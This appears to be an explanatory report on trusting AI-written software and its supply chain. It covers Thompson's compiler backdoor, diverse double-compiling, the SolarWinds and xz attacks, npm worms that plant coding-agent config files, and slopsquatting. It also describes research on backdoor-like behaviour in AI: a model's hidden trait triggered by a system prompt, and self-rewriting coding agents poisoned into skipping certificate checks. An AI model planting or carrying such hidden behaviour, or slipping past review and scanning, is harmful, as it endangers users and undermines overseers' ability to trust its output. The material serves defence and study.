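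A model that writes more working code does not necessarily write more secure code. Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro with SWE-agent. To compare the models fairly, Zhao, Wang and colleagues also compared them on just the tasks that all four models had solved. On these tasks, averaged over the frameworks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

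*BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on writing the server side of a web application from scratch. Its 392 tasks combined 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, and even the leading models rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. Both benchmarks are good evidence that functional tests can miss insecure code, but they don't show how often the models of late 2026 write it, because those models are much stronger than the ones tested.

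### Can security be added to the specification?

If all these failures come from missing requirements, writing the requirements down should help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tried a simple form of this with Claude 4 Sonnet and SWE-agent. Their standard instructions already included a general reminder about security. In one variation, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list. In another, the instructions named the type of weakness the task was designed to test.

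| Instructions | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Instructions name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the weakness for the agent added only about six secure solutions out of 186. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been correct and secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on security and neglected other requirements. When the agent had to name the weaknesses itself, it listed about seven per task, though there was usually only one, and it often missed that one.

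This is a weak test of the reply, because the name of a weakness is not a precise requirement. "Avoid timing leaks" doesn't tell a programmer that accounts without a password need a dummy calculation. A precise requirement for constant-time code compares two runs, r₁ and r₂:

if public(r₁) = public(r₂), then trace(r₁) = trace(r₂).

Here public(r) is everything in the input that is not secret, and trace(r) is the sequence of branches the program takes and memory addresses it uses. A program that branches on a key bit violates the requirement even if all its outputs are right.

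De Moura uses a similar but hypothetical case in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* to argue for proof. An AI rewrites a library for encrypted connections and introduces a branch that depends on the key. The code passes every test, but an attempt to prove it constant-time fails at once. An expert looking for branches on secret data could find one in the source, so De Moura goes too far in calling the flaw invisible to code review. But the essay correctly adds that the proof has to be at the right level of abstraction. HACL* had a proof about its source code, and compilation introduced the leaks.

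The requirement therefore has to hold for the machine code. Developers can check the machine code directly, as *Binsec/Rel* does, or use a compiler that preserves the property. *Formalization of security* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs that two compilers preserve constant-time behaviour: Jasmin's, for a language designed for cryptography, and a slightly modified version of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Jasmin can also erase leftover data, such as the forgotten password, before a sensitive function returns. *FreeSBee* (2026) adds a step to CompCert that removes timing differences from the parts of a program that handle secrets.

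Schneider and colleagues note that special compilers support few kinds of processor and may need experts to mark which data is secret, so most Linux software is compiled with GCC or LLVM instead. Someone also has to know that a requirement is needed, but in a survey of 62 C programmers, Xu and colleagues found that many did not know that compilers assume a program has no undefined behaviour.

A requirement about branches and addresses also covers only what the program's own instructions do, not the work a processor starts after a wrong guess and then abandons. Spectre exploits that work, so code that met the requirement in 2017 could still leak. *VellSSLH* states a stronger requirement that covers the abandoned work too. The programmer marks each input as public or secret, and the compiler adds the necessary protections. The project added 337,040 lines of code and proofs to an existing formal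 model of LLVM's intermediate language, and it covers only one variant of Spectre.

Adding security requirements to a specification works for leaks that people have identified and can describe. But attackers have also recovered secrets from a device's power consumption and heat, and a program can meet both the ordinary constant-time requirement and the stronger one while its power use still varies with its key. A team that expects attackers to have physical access to its devices would need a separate requirement for power use and a way to measure it on the actual hardware.

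## Compilers and models that add what the source does not contain

GCC's removal of the null check from Linux followed from the rules of C, so an expert could in principle have predicted it by reading the source. But if someone has tampered with a compiler's machine code, an expert can't predict from the source what the compiler will do. It can add a back door to the programs it translates, even though the back door appears in neither their source code nor the compiler's. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source may not remove the tampering, because the rebuild itself requires a compiler, and if that is the old one, it can pass the tampering on to the new one.

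### The Air Force review of Multics

Karger and Schell (1974) described this attack in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, a review for the US Air Force. Multics was an operating system that let many people share one large computer. They called a hidden way into a system a trap door. If an attacker put one in the system's machine code, nobody reading the source would see it, but it would vanish when the owners recompiled the system.

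A trap door in the compiler would survive recompilation, because the compiler could add it again whenever it translated the core of the operating system. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, the language it translated, so it could also add the same behaviour to new versions of itself. Karger and Schell put the cost at less than $20,000, a trivial sum for a foreign intelligence agency.

Karger and Schell also tested whether a manufacturer would notice a simpler trap door. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recalled putting a harmless one into the Multics development system at MIT. Honeywell, the manufacturer, shipped it to the Pentagon. It was discovered about a year after the review appeared, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply source code so that staff could recompile the system themselves, but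 a trap door in the compiler would have defeated that precaution.

### Thompson's three ideas

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built such a compiler and explained it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify, which was the Multics review.

The lecture begins with programs that print an exact copy of their own source code. Thompson points out that such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will copy that too.

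He then shows that a compiler can pass on a fact that its source no longer contains. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add \v to a C compiler written in C, a programmer first writes the number 11 into the source and compiles it with the old compiler. The new compiler can translate \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. Each later compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, although 11 no longer appears in the source.

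Thompson combined these ideas in a compiler that made two additions. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for any user. When it compiled a C compiler, it added the code for making both additions. Thompson could then restore the compiler's original source. Neither program's source would show anything wrong, but rebuilding both programs from source with the altered compiler would bring back the secret password.

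Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He said he could also have chosen an assembler or a processor's microcode, where tampering would be even harder to detect.

For *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), Cox obtained the code from Thompson and ran it. The code dates from 1975 and is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler. Cox concludes from several accounts that a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and that the group noticed this and eventually ended up with a clean version. Thompson recalled in 2023 that the group broke the attack without finding out what it was. In either case, the clue was in the machine code, not the source.

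Thompson's compiler never spread beyond that group, but criminals later used a similar method. In 2009 a worm called Win32.Induc attacked the Delphi compiler, so that applications compiled on an infected computer carried the worm.

### Checking one compiler with another

A second compiler can expose the tampering. Henry Spencer proposed the method in 1998, and Wheeler (2010) worked it out in detail in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, first published in 2005. Let A be the machine code of the suspect compiler, s the source code from which it was supposedly compiled, and T a compiler from an unrelated supplier. Let c(s, X) be the machine code that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, where the supplier used A itself to build A from s, the method has four steps.

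1. Compile s with A and check that the result, c(s, A), is identical to A. This confirms that the build is repeatable, but a tampered compiler can pass.
2. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, B = c(s, T).
3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get c(s, B).
4. Compare c(s, B) with A, bit by bit.

B's machine code will differ from A's because T and A translate source code in different ways. Two compilers may use different instructions for the averaging program, but both versions return 5 when given 4 and 6. If s is A's source, A and B are translations of the same program, so they should give the same output for the same input. In step 1, A produced A when given s, so B should produce A too. If A contains a hidden addition, B won't have it, because nobody used A to make B. c(s, B) won't have it either, so the comparison will show a difference.

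All this depends on repeatable builds. Some compilers record the time or a file name in their output, which spoils the comparison. An attempt to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, failed because the project had not recorded everything needed to rebuild it exactly.

T must also give every construct in s, including nonstandard ones, the meaning that s relies on. Neither T nor the computer it runs on may contain tampering that would affect this build in the same way as the tampering in A. T may have other back doors. It may also be very slow, since it has to compile only one program.

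*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, reports four tests.

| Compiler under test | Second compiler | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tcc, a small C compiler | GCC | Different at first because of two faults in tcc, then identical |
| A correct Lisp compiler | GNU Clisp | Identical |
| The same Lisp compiler with a back door | GNU Clisp | Different |
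| GCC 3.0.4 | Intel's compiler | Identical |

The tampered Lisp compiler passed step 1 but failed step 4, and the difference showed code that looked for a login program. A mismatch doesn't have to mean tampering. In the test of tcc, one fault made the compiler choose needlessly long forms of some instructions, and another left two bytes of certain constants unset. Wheeler had to work around both before the results matched.

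If the assumptions hold, a match proves that A corresponds to s. It doesn't prove that s is free of mistakes or back doors, so someone still has to read s. If a model wrote the compiler and nobody has read its source, a match proves only that the machine code is a faithful translation of unread code. Each release also needs its own check. Otherwise, an attacker could put malicious source into one version and delete it from the next, because by then the compiler would reproduce the attack without it.

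Finding a suitable second compiler has been difficult. Intel's, for example, could not easily compile several newer versions of GCC. Models may make this easier, now that agents like Carlini's can write a C compiler. Carlini's compiler produces inefficient code, which would not matter here, but mistranslations would. The person doing the check would also need some reason to believe that the model had not given the second compiler the same back door as the first.

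### Starting from a seed that people can inspect

Another approach is to rebuild everything from a starting point that people can check. Cox describes how to do this for the programming language Go. The Go 1.4 compiler is written in C, and anyone can use it to compile Go 1.5, then use that to compile Go 1.6, and so on up to the current version. No version has to compile itself, so a back door can't survive merely by copying itself from one build of a compiler to the next.

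The C compiler that builds Go 1.4 remains part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check. For a whole operating system, the trusted base includes the bootstrap seed, the ready-made programs that the first build starts from. The seed of NixOS, a Linux distribution, has about twenty programs, including a C compiler. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, tampered with one of them, a utility that is not a compiler, and changed no source code. The tampering survived each rebuild of the utility and reached almost every program in a complete graphical installer.

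A smaller seed leaves less to check. The seed might be a program of a few hundred bytes that only converts typed hexadecimal digits into the bytes they stand for. A person can check every byte against the processor's manual, then use the program to build a simple assembler, the assembler to build a minimal C compiler, and that compiler to build an older version of GCC, which can build newer ones. Every stage after the seed has source code that people can read.

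Reading all of it takes a lot of work, and the first program still has to run on a processor, and usually an operating system, that this method doesn't check. Someone who distrusts one machine can repeat the process on a very different one and compare the results.

### Do a model's weights have a source?

A model that writes code now does part of a compiler's old job, turning people's instructions into something closer to what the computer runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model's weights carry out algorithms just as machine code does, so anyone who can change the weights could hide a back door in them. *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture by Khachaturov (2026), describes the change as a shift from deterministic compilers to probabilistic models, and from source that people can audit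 to opaque training data.

For a model's weights, the closest equivalent to source code is the training data and the training program. Diverse double-compiling can't work on these, because it relies on the C language to give s a definite meaning, so that any two correct translations of s behave alike. Training data doesn't define how a model should behave in this way. If two developers trained different kinds of model on the same text, the models would behave differently and neither would be wrong. Even repeating one developer's training run is unlikely to produce identical weights, because training normally involves random choices. The comparison in step 4 would therefore show a difference whether or not anyone had tampered with the model.

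Models can inherit unwanted behavior from other models, much as compilers can from the compilers used to build them, because developers train models partly on text that other models wrote. Security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Herb Sutter's blog post *Schneier on LLM vulnerabilities, agentic AI, and “trusting trust”* (2025), argues that an attacker could poison a model's training data and exploit it years later, and that each phase of training compounds earlier compromises. He compares this to Thompson's attack. Experiments published in 2026 show that such inheritance is possible in models, though much less dependable than in Thompson's compiler.

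### A liking for wolves, passed on through numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied an effect, first reported in 2025, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love wolves and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything but numbers and separators, and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

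Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned a wolf. After training, the rate depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One system prompt began "You are Qwen", the model's real name, and another began "You are ChatGPT".

| System prompt during training | Wolf answers with the Qwen prompt | With no prompt | With the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
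| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Someone who inspected the training data would see only numbers. A tester who used only the Qwen prompt would conclude that the second student almost never mentions wolves, although it does so 96% of the time with the ChatGPT prompt. The ChatGPT prompt triggers the hidden behaviour, as the login program does in Thompson's attack.

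However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained these students with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when training could change all the weights. The effect did not appear for dolphins or in the model Llama 3.1. Earlier researchers found the effect in OpenAI models, but they used a training service whose method OpenAI does not publish.

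*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, and that these traits fall into clusters. A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss what a student has picked up. However, a trait such as a liking for wolves is very different from a back door in a login program.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

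*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tried an attack closer to Thompson's. It used research agents that attempt a set of coding tasks, review the results, and then rewrite their own instructions and tools before the next round, while the underlying model stays the same. The attacker can supply the tasks but can't change the original agent or its model.

In the most successful attack, the agent could pass the tasks only by writing code that didn't check a website's certificate, a check that protects users from someone impersonating the site. Roesner and Kohno then gave later versions of the agent ordinary tasks that offered no reason to skip the check. One system, Hyperagents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, often still skipped it because the agent had added doing so to its own instructions.

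Other attempts failed. The attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine didn't work until the researchers changed an internal prompt that called for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks. Attacks also failed with some models and some types of weakness. Thompson's compiler inserted its password every time, but the success of these attacks depended on things the attacker didn't control.

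Agents that had picked up a bad habit often kept it, even after further rounds of self-improvement on clean tasks, so a team shouldn't assume that such tasks will remove it. But the habit is stored in written instructions and tools, not in the model's weights, so people can open the files and look for it.

### What reading the output can catch

A compromised model also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because it has to write its back door into the program's source code, where a reader may see it, whereas Thompson's back door was absent from the source of the login program. To skip the certificate check, for instance, the code has to contain an explicit instruction to accept an unverified connection. The reader would still need to know what the code is for, because skipping the check can be reasonable on a company's internal servers.

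This advantage disappears if nobody reads the code, and shrinks if the reader isn't independent of the writer. According to Wheeler, Thompson also tampered with the disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions, so that it would hide the back door. A team that asks one model to both write and review a program takes a similar risk, since whatever led the model to add a back door may also lead it to approve one.

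Human readers can be fooled as well. In the Underhanded C Contest, which Wheeler mentions, entrants write programs that look innocent but do something malicious.

### Can a second model play the part of the second compiler?

If a team has two models from unrelated companies write the same program, it can only compare the results by running both on the same inputs and checking whether the answers match, an old technique called N-version programming. Comparing the programs bit by bit doesn't work because two correct programs may look nothing alike, and as Wheeler notes, no method can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent.

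N-version programming assumes that programs written separately will fail independently. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested this assumption. They ran a million inputs through programs that different people had written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is probably because some parts of a specification are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

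Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail together on 0.01% of inputs. But suppose all the failures come from a difficult 2% of inputs, on which each program independently has a 50% chance of failing. Each still fails on 1% of all inputs, but both fail together on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is fifty times as often. If they then give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't reveal the error.

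Wheeler explains why this doesn't undermine diverse double-compiling. That method looks for deliberate tampering, which two suppliers are very unlikely to introduce in the same way by accident, and only one input matters, the compiler's source. Comparing two models' programs keeps part of the first advantage, since a back door planted in one model is unlikely to exist in an unrelated one. It loses the second advantage because the programs must handle many inputs, and if a rare input triggers the back door, the team may never try it.

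It is also hard to know how unrelated two models are. GCC and Intel's compiler came from separate organisations, and Wheeler argues that their licences made it unlikely they shared much code. But models from different companies may have learned from the same poisoned web page, or from each other's output. Wheeler also suggests using a second compiler much older than the one under test, because it could hardly contain an attack on a compiler that didn't exist when it was written. Similarly, an old model can't have learned from a page that appeared after its training ended, but it may not be good enough to write the program.

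Two models may also disagree for innocent reasons, such as the ambiguous entry criteria in Maji's study of clinical trials. A team would have to investigate every disagreement to find the few that mattered.

Comparing two models' programs is most useful when the specification is precise and the possible inputs are few. Di Santi's authorisation rules allow so few valid requests that a team could run both programs on all of them. If each program's answer depends only on the request, a back door in one program that wrongly grants a valid request would make the two disagree, unless the other program made the same mistake.

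## When the shipped software differs from the reviewed software

Users may run different software from what a team reviewed, even if the team tested the program, read it and compared it with a second model's version. Software goes through several steps between the approved source and a user's computer, and it can change at any of them.

1. The repository, a shared store of source code and its history, holds the version that reviewers approved. Anyone with permission to write to it can change that version later.
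2. The product uses dependencies, which are packages of code that other people wrote. The build process downloads them from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. These packages often have dependencies of their own.
3. A build machine compiles the source. Other programs on that machine may be able to alter the files before the compiler reads them.
4. The team packs the result into an archive or installer, which may contain files that the repository doesn't.
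5. An update service delivers the package to users, often automatically.

Let s be the source that reviewers approved, t the source that the build tools X actually read, and P the program that users receive. With c(t, X) again standing for what X produces from t, the review applies to the users' program only if

t = s and P = c(t, X).

In the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and the xz attack of 2024, t was different from s.

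### SolarWinds: a file swapped during the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders put a program called Sunspot on the company's build server. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate, describes how the program worked. Sunspot checked every second whether Microsoft's build tool was running. When it found the tool compiling Orion, it replaced one source file with a copy that contained a backdoor, now known as Sunburst. When the build finished, it put the original file back.

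The intruders took care not to break the build, because a failed build would have made the developers investigate. Before replacing the file, Sunspot checked its hash, a fingerprint of its contents. The intruders also surrounded their code with instructions that turned off compiler warnings, to keep warnings about it out of the build log.

According to Krebs on Security (2021), the attackers rehearsed the method by putting test code in an Orion update of October 2019, and by February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it to customers as an ordinary update.

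Someone reading the repository would not have found the extra code, because the altered file existed only on the build server during a build. Someone who decompiled the shipped program, turning it back into approximate source code, could have seen it. But the intruders had given the code bland names and compressed its text, so the reader would probably have needed the real source for comparison.

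The security firm FireEye uncovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own company. The intruders had left the build environment six months earlier, Vumetric (2021) reports. SolarWinds had also missed two possible warnings, both customer support inquiries that it later linked to the attack, according to SC Media. Most customers had little to notice because the intruders sent further malware to only a few hundred of them, SecurityWeek reports.

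### xz: a script that was only in the archive

xz is a compression tool that most Linux systems include. In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins through ssh, the usual way to log in to a remote computer, were using a lot of processor time on a development version of Debian, a Linux distribution. A refused login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the delay to a backdoor in xz.

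The backdoor had two parts. One was a pair of compressed files in the repository, labelled as test data, which held most of the malicious code, disguised. The other was an extra line in a build script. That line was in the project's released archives but not in its repository. When someone compiled xz from one of these archives, the line started a process that unpacked the hidden code and added it to xz's library.

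On Debian and several other distributions, the ssh server uses this library indirectly. These distributions modify the server to work with systemd, which manages a computer's services, and part of systemd uses the library. The hidden code used this connection to take over a function that the server calls when it checks a login key. Freund had not yet worked out exactly what the code did, but thought it probably let an attacker in.

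Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that nothing looked wrong in the repository. A very suspicious reader might have asked why no test in version 5.6.0 used the new test files. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line, but such archives normally include generated build scripts that the repository lacks, so a difference would not have seemed alarming.

The malicious code was also hard to notice. It entered the library only on one kind of Linux system, and only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package, the formats distributions use. Freund thought the packaging condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The server still correctly refused the login, so a functional test would have passed, but the delay revealed the backdoor. By then, few distributions had adopted the affected versions outside pre-release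 systems.

### Packages that spread themselves

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud, malware that copies itself without further help from its author, began to spread through npm. Many npm packages run a script during installation, and the worm used one to steal passwords and access tokens from the developer's machine. It then used these to publish infected versions of every package the developer controlled, and each new installation repeated the process. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the same loop in three attacks of 2026.

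The largest of these was ChainDrop. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that ChainDrop began on 4 August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of the storage library keyv. By the next day it had reached more than 430 packages. The security firm Aikido later counted at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*.

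A reader of the source could have seen the malicious code in some of these packages but not in others. The attackers put their files in keyv's public repository, but they released the new version immediately, before anyone could object. Many other infected versions matched no change in any repository. Microsoft found that the worm downloaded the latest published package, added itself, raised the version number and published the result. The second condition failed for these versions, because P was no longer what the build had produced.

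Testing a new package on a developer's machine comes too late, because the install script runs first. Turning off install scripts blocks this route but not others. In July 2026, attackers put malware in packages for AsyncAPI, a format for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) found that the malware ran when a program loaded the package. Scanning is also unreliable. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, describes four npm releases in September that got past the registry's malware scanning, even though they carried a version of the worm that researchers had already documented.

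Some of these worms also use coding agents. ChainDrop could add configuration files for Claude and Visual Studio Code to any repository it could write to. A developer who later opened the project with either tool might restart the malware, even after removing the infected package. Reviewers who focus on source code may not check these files. In October, a worm in the npm package of the company Tensorlake searched for Claude's configuration files and cloud passwords. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) warns that the worm also deleted the user's home directory if someone revoked the stolen GitHub tokens, which is normally the first thing a victim should do.

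### Code that looks like blank space

Sometimes a reviewer can't see malicious code that is in the source they are reading. Unicode, the standard set of characters for computer text, includes some that are invisible in editors. An attacker can encode a program in these characters and add a short piece of ordinary code that decodes and runs it.

In October 2025 researchers found this method in a campaign they named GlassWorm. Endor Labs' *How GlassWorm Exploited Unicode Shadows in VS Code Supply Chains* reports that the campaign used Visual Studio Code extensions that people had downloaded more than 35,000 times. Tom's Hardware reports that between 3 and 9 March 2026 the attackers compromised at least 151 GitHub repositories, where their code would look like empty space to a developer reviewing a change.

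The decoder is visible, so a careful reader could still ask why the program decodes and runs apparently empty text. For this attack, an automatic check is more dependable than a human reader, because a simple tool can flag every invisible character without understanding the code.

Attackers can also spread the evidence across several packages. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes malware that stays locked until other Python packages supply the key, so someone who examines one of the eight packages by itself might find nothing wrong.

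### Package names that models invent

When a model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install the package, which is called slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models name nonexistent packages. Each model received about 40,000 programming questions in April 2026, and Churilov checked the packages they named against the live registries in November.

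| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package | Answers with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. An earlier study asked models from 2023 and 2024 the same questions. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. In the new group, DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, does not stand out as the open models did in the earlier study. The best new model did no better than the best model in that study.

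All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these could catch users of any of the five models. This seems uncommon so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 gained a package within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

These figures leave out the most dangerous case, a name that an attacker has already registered. Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package of that name existed when the model wrote it, so the attacker's package would count as real. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested small models that run on a user's own computer, found that half of the wrong names already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages. An agent that only checks whether a package exists would accept them.

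Coding agents sometimes try to install packages that don't exist, though an agent that searches the registry should do this less often than Churilov's models, which answered from memory. In January 2026 a researcher at Aikido registered the name react-codeshift, which a model had apparently made by combining the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. By the time the researcher registered it, the name had spread to 237 repositories and agents were trying to install the package every day, according to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* says that no person had reviewed the original files.

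### A decision that nobody reviews

A real package can also be a bad choice. When an agent adds a dependency, the proposed change may show only the package's name and version number, not its code or the code of its own dependencies. A person or model that reads the whole change therefore sees almost none of the code it brings in. Specifications seldom cover which packages to use, and functional tests pass as long as the package works.

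Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 changes to dependencies in popular GitHub projects.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a publicly known vulnerability | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Dependency changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

When an agent chose a vulnerable version, a safe one was available 87% of the time. Agents' bad choices were also harder to undo. In 37% of them, the nearest safe version was a major upgrade, which may break existing code, compared with 13% for people. The table shows that agents choose many vulnerable versions, but it doesn't prove that they choose worse than people, because the two groups may have had different tasks, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge.

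Agents rarely add new dependencies. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 changes proposed by agents added one, and three quarters of those specified a version. A team could therefore have a person approve every new dependency without giving them much to read, though that person would still have to judge the package as well as its name.

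Another approach takes the choice of version away from the agent. *YUL* (2026) looks up each package in the registry and blocks any version but the latest, because telling an agent to prefer recent versions doesn't guarantee that it will. This protects against old versions with known faults, but on 4 August the latest version of keyv was the infected one. After ChainDrop, Microsoft recommended the opposite precaution, an npm setting that blocks any release younger than a chosen age.

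Waiting a few days before installing an update works well against worms, which researchers often find within hours. It would have done little against the SolarWinds attack, whose backdoor was in use for months. Waiting also delays security fixes, so teams need a way to install urgent ones sooner.

### What each defence proves

Several defences help users to confirm where a program came from. Each proves something narrower than that the program is safe.

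| Defence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned dependency | The package is identical to the one the team chose earlier | Malicious code that was there when the team chose it |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact package | Malicious code that was there when they signed it |
| Reproducible build | Compiling the stated source again gives the same program | Malicious code in the source |
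| Build attestation | A build service recorded which source and process produced the package | Malicious code in the source or inside that process |
| Ingredient list | The supplier has listed these components | Anything wrong with a component, or missing from the list |

A team pins a dependency by recording its version and hash. The build then rejects any release that doesn't match, so a compromised release can't enter until someone updates the record. An agent that automatically updates the record removes most of this protection.

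SolarWinds and xz both show the limits of signatures, which show who produced a package, or at least whose key they used, but not what the package does. SolarWinds signed the backdoored updates itself. In the discussion after Freund's report, Liguori (2024), in *Re*, pointed out that xz's attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key, and advised people not to trust even the project's older archives.

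A reproducible build is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on the supplier's machines. An independent party compiles s and compares the result with P. This would have exposed Sunspot, which was only on SolarWinds' server, though only someone with access to Orion's private source could have tried it. With xz, two people who each built the Debian package from the archive would have got identical programs with the same backdoor. Only a build from the repository would have been different. The results also match if everyone uses the same tampered compiler, a problem that diverse double-compiling addresses.

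### A valid record of a compromised build

A build attestation is a signed record of how a package was built. SLSA, a widely used set of standards, grades build services by how much users can rely on these records. An attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, tested this approach.

According to SLSA (2026), the attacker proposed a change to the project, and an automatic process ran the proposed code with more access than it should have had. The code left altered files in a store that the release process later reused. During the next release, the attacker's code took over the release process's identity and used it to publish. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes.

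Each package had a valid attestation naming the right repository and release process, so anyone who checked these details would have accepted it.

devtake calls this the first malicious npm package with a valid record at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA replies that the service didn't meet that level. Level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs its records, and npm's built-in system provides this. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds apart, so that one can't alter files another will use or reach the signing key. SLSA argues that a service that did this would have blocked the attack. SLSA is defending its own standard here, but the argument seems right, since the attack depended on a shared store and a signing identity within the attacker's reach.

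Level 3 would not have helped with keyv, because the malicious files were in the repository. Even a perfectly isolated build would have compiled them and accurately recorded that it had used them. SLSA has separate source code requirements for such cases. These provide a record of whether a change went through the required review, but not of how closely anyone read it.

Ordinary monitoring would have worked faster than any of these checks. The TanStack release processes failed, but new packages appeared anyway, and an alert for that combination could have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes after the packages appeared.

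An ingredient list, also called a software bill of materials, is most useful after someone discovers a compromised component. When Freund reported the backdoor in xz, an organisation with complete lists could have searched them for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The list for an ssh server would have to include indirect dependencies, because the server doesn't depend on xz directly. For SolarWinds, a list of Orion's components would have shown nothing unusual, because the backdoor was in Orion's own code.

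## Machine-checked proofs from specification to machine code

Signatures and build records can show where a program came from, but not whether it does the right thing. Tests give some evidence that it does, but only for the inputs tested, while a proof can cover every input. Testing the averaging function on every pair of inputs is impractical, but proving it correct takes a few lines.

Take the version that halves both numbers, adds the halves, and then adds 1 if both numbers are odd. Write a = 2i + r and b = 2j + s, where the remainders r and s are each 0 or 1. Then

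(a + b) ÷ 2 = i + j + (r + s) ÷ 2.

Since i + j is a whole number, rounding down affects only the last term, which becomes 1 if r and s are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The function calculates exactly this. It also cannot overflow, because neither i nor j can exceed 2,147,483,647, so the result is at most 4,294,967,295, which fits in 32 bits.

People can overlook a mistake in an argument like this, especially a long one. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, therefore requires every step to be written in a formal language. A small program called the proof kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a model can write it and nobody has to read it.

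### How guarantees join

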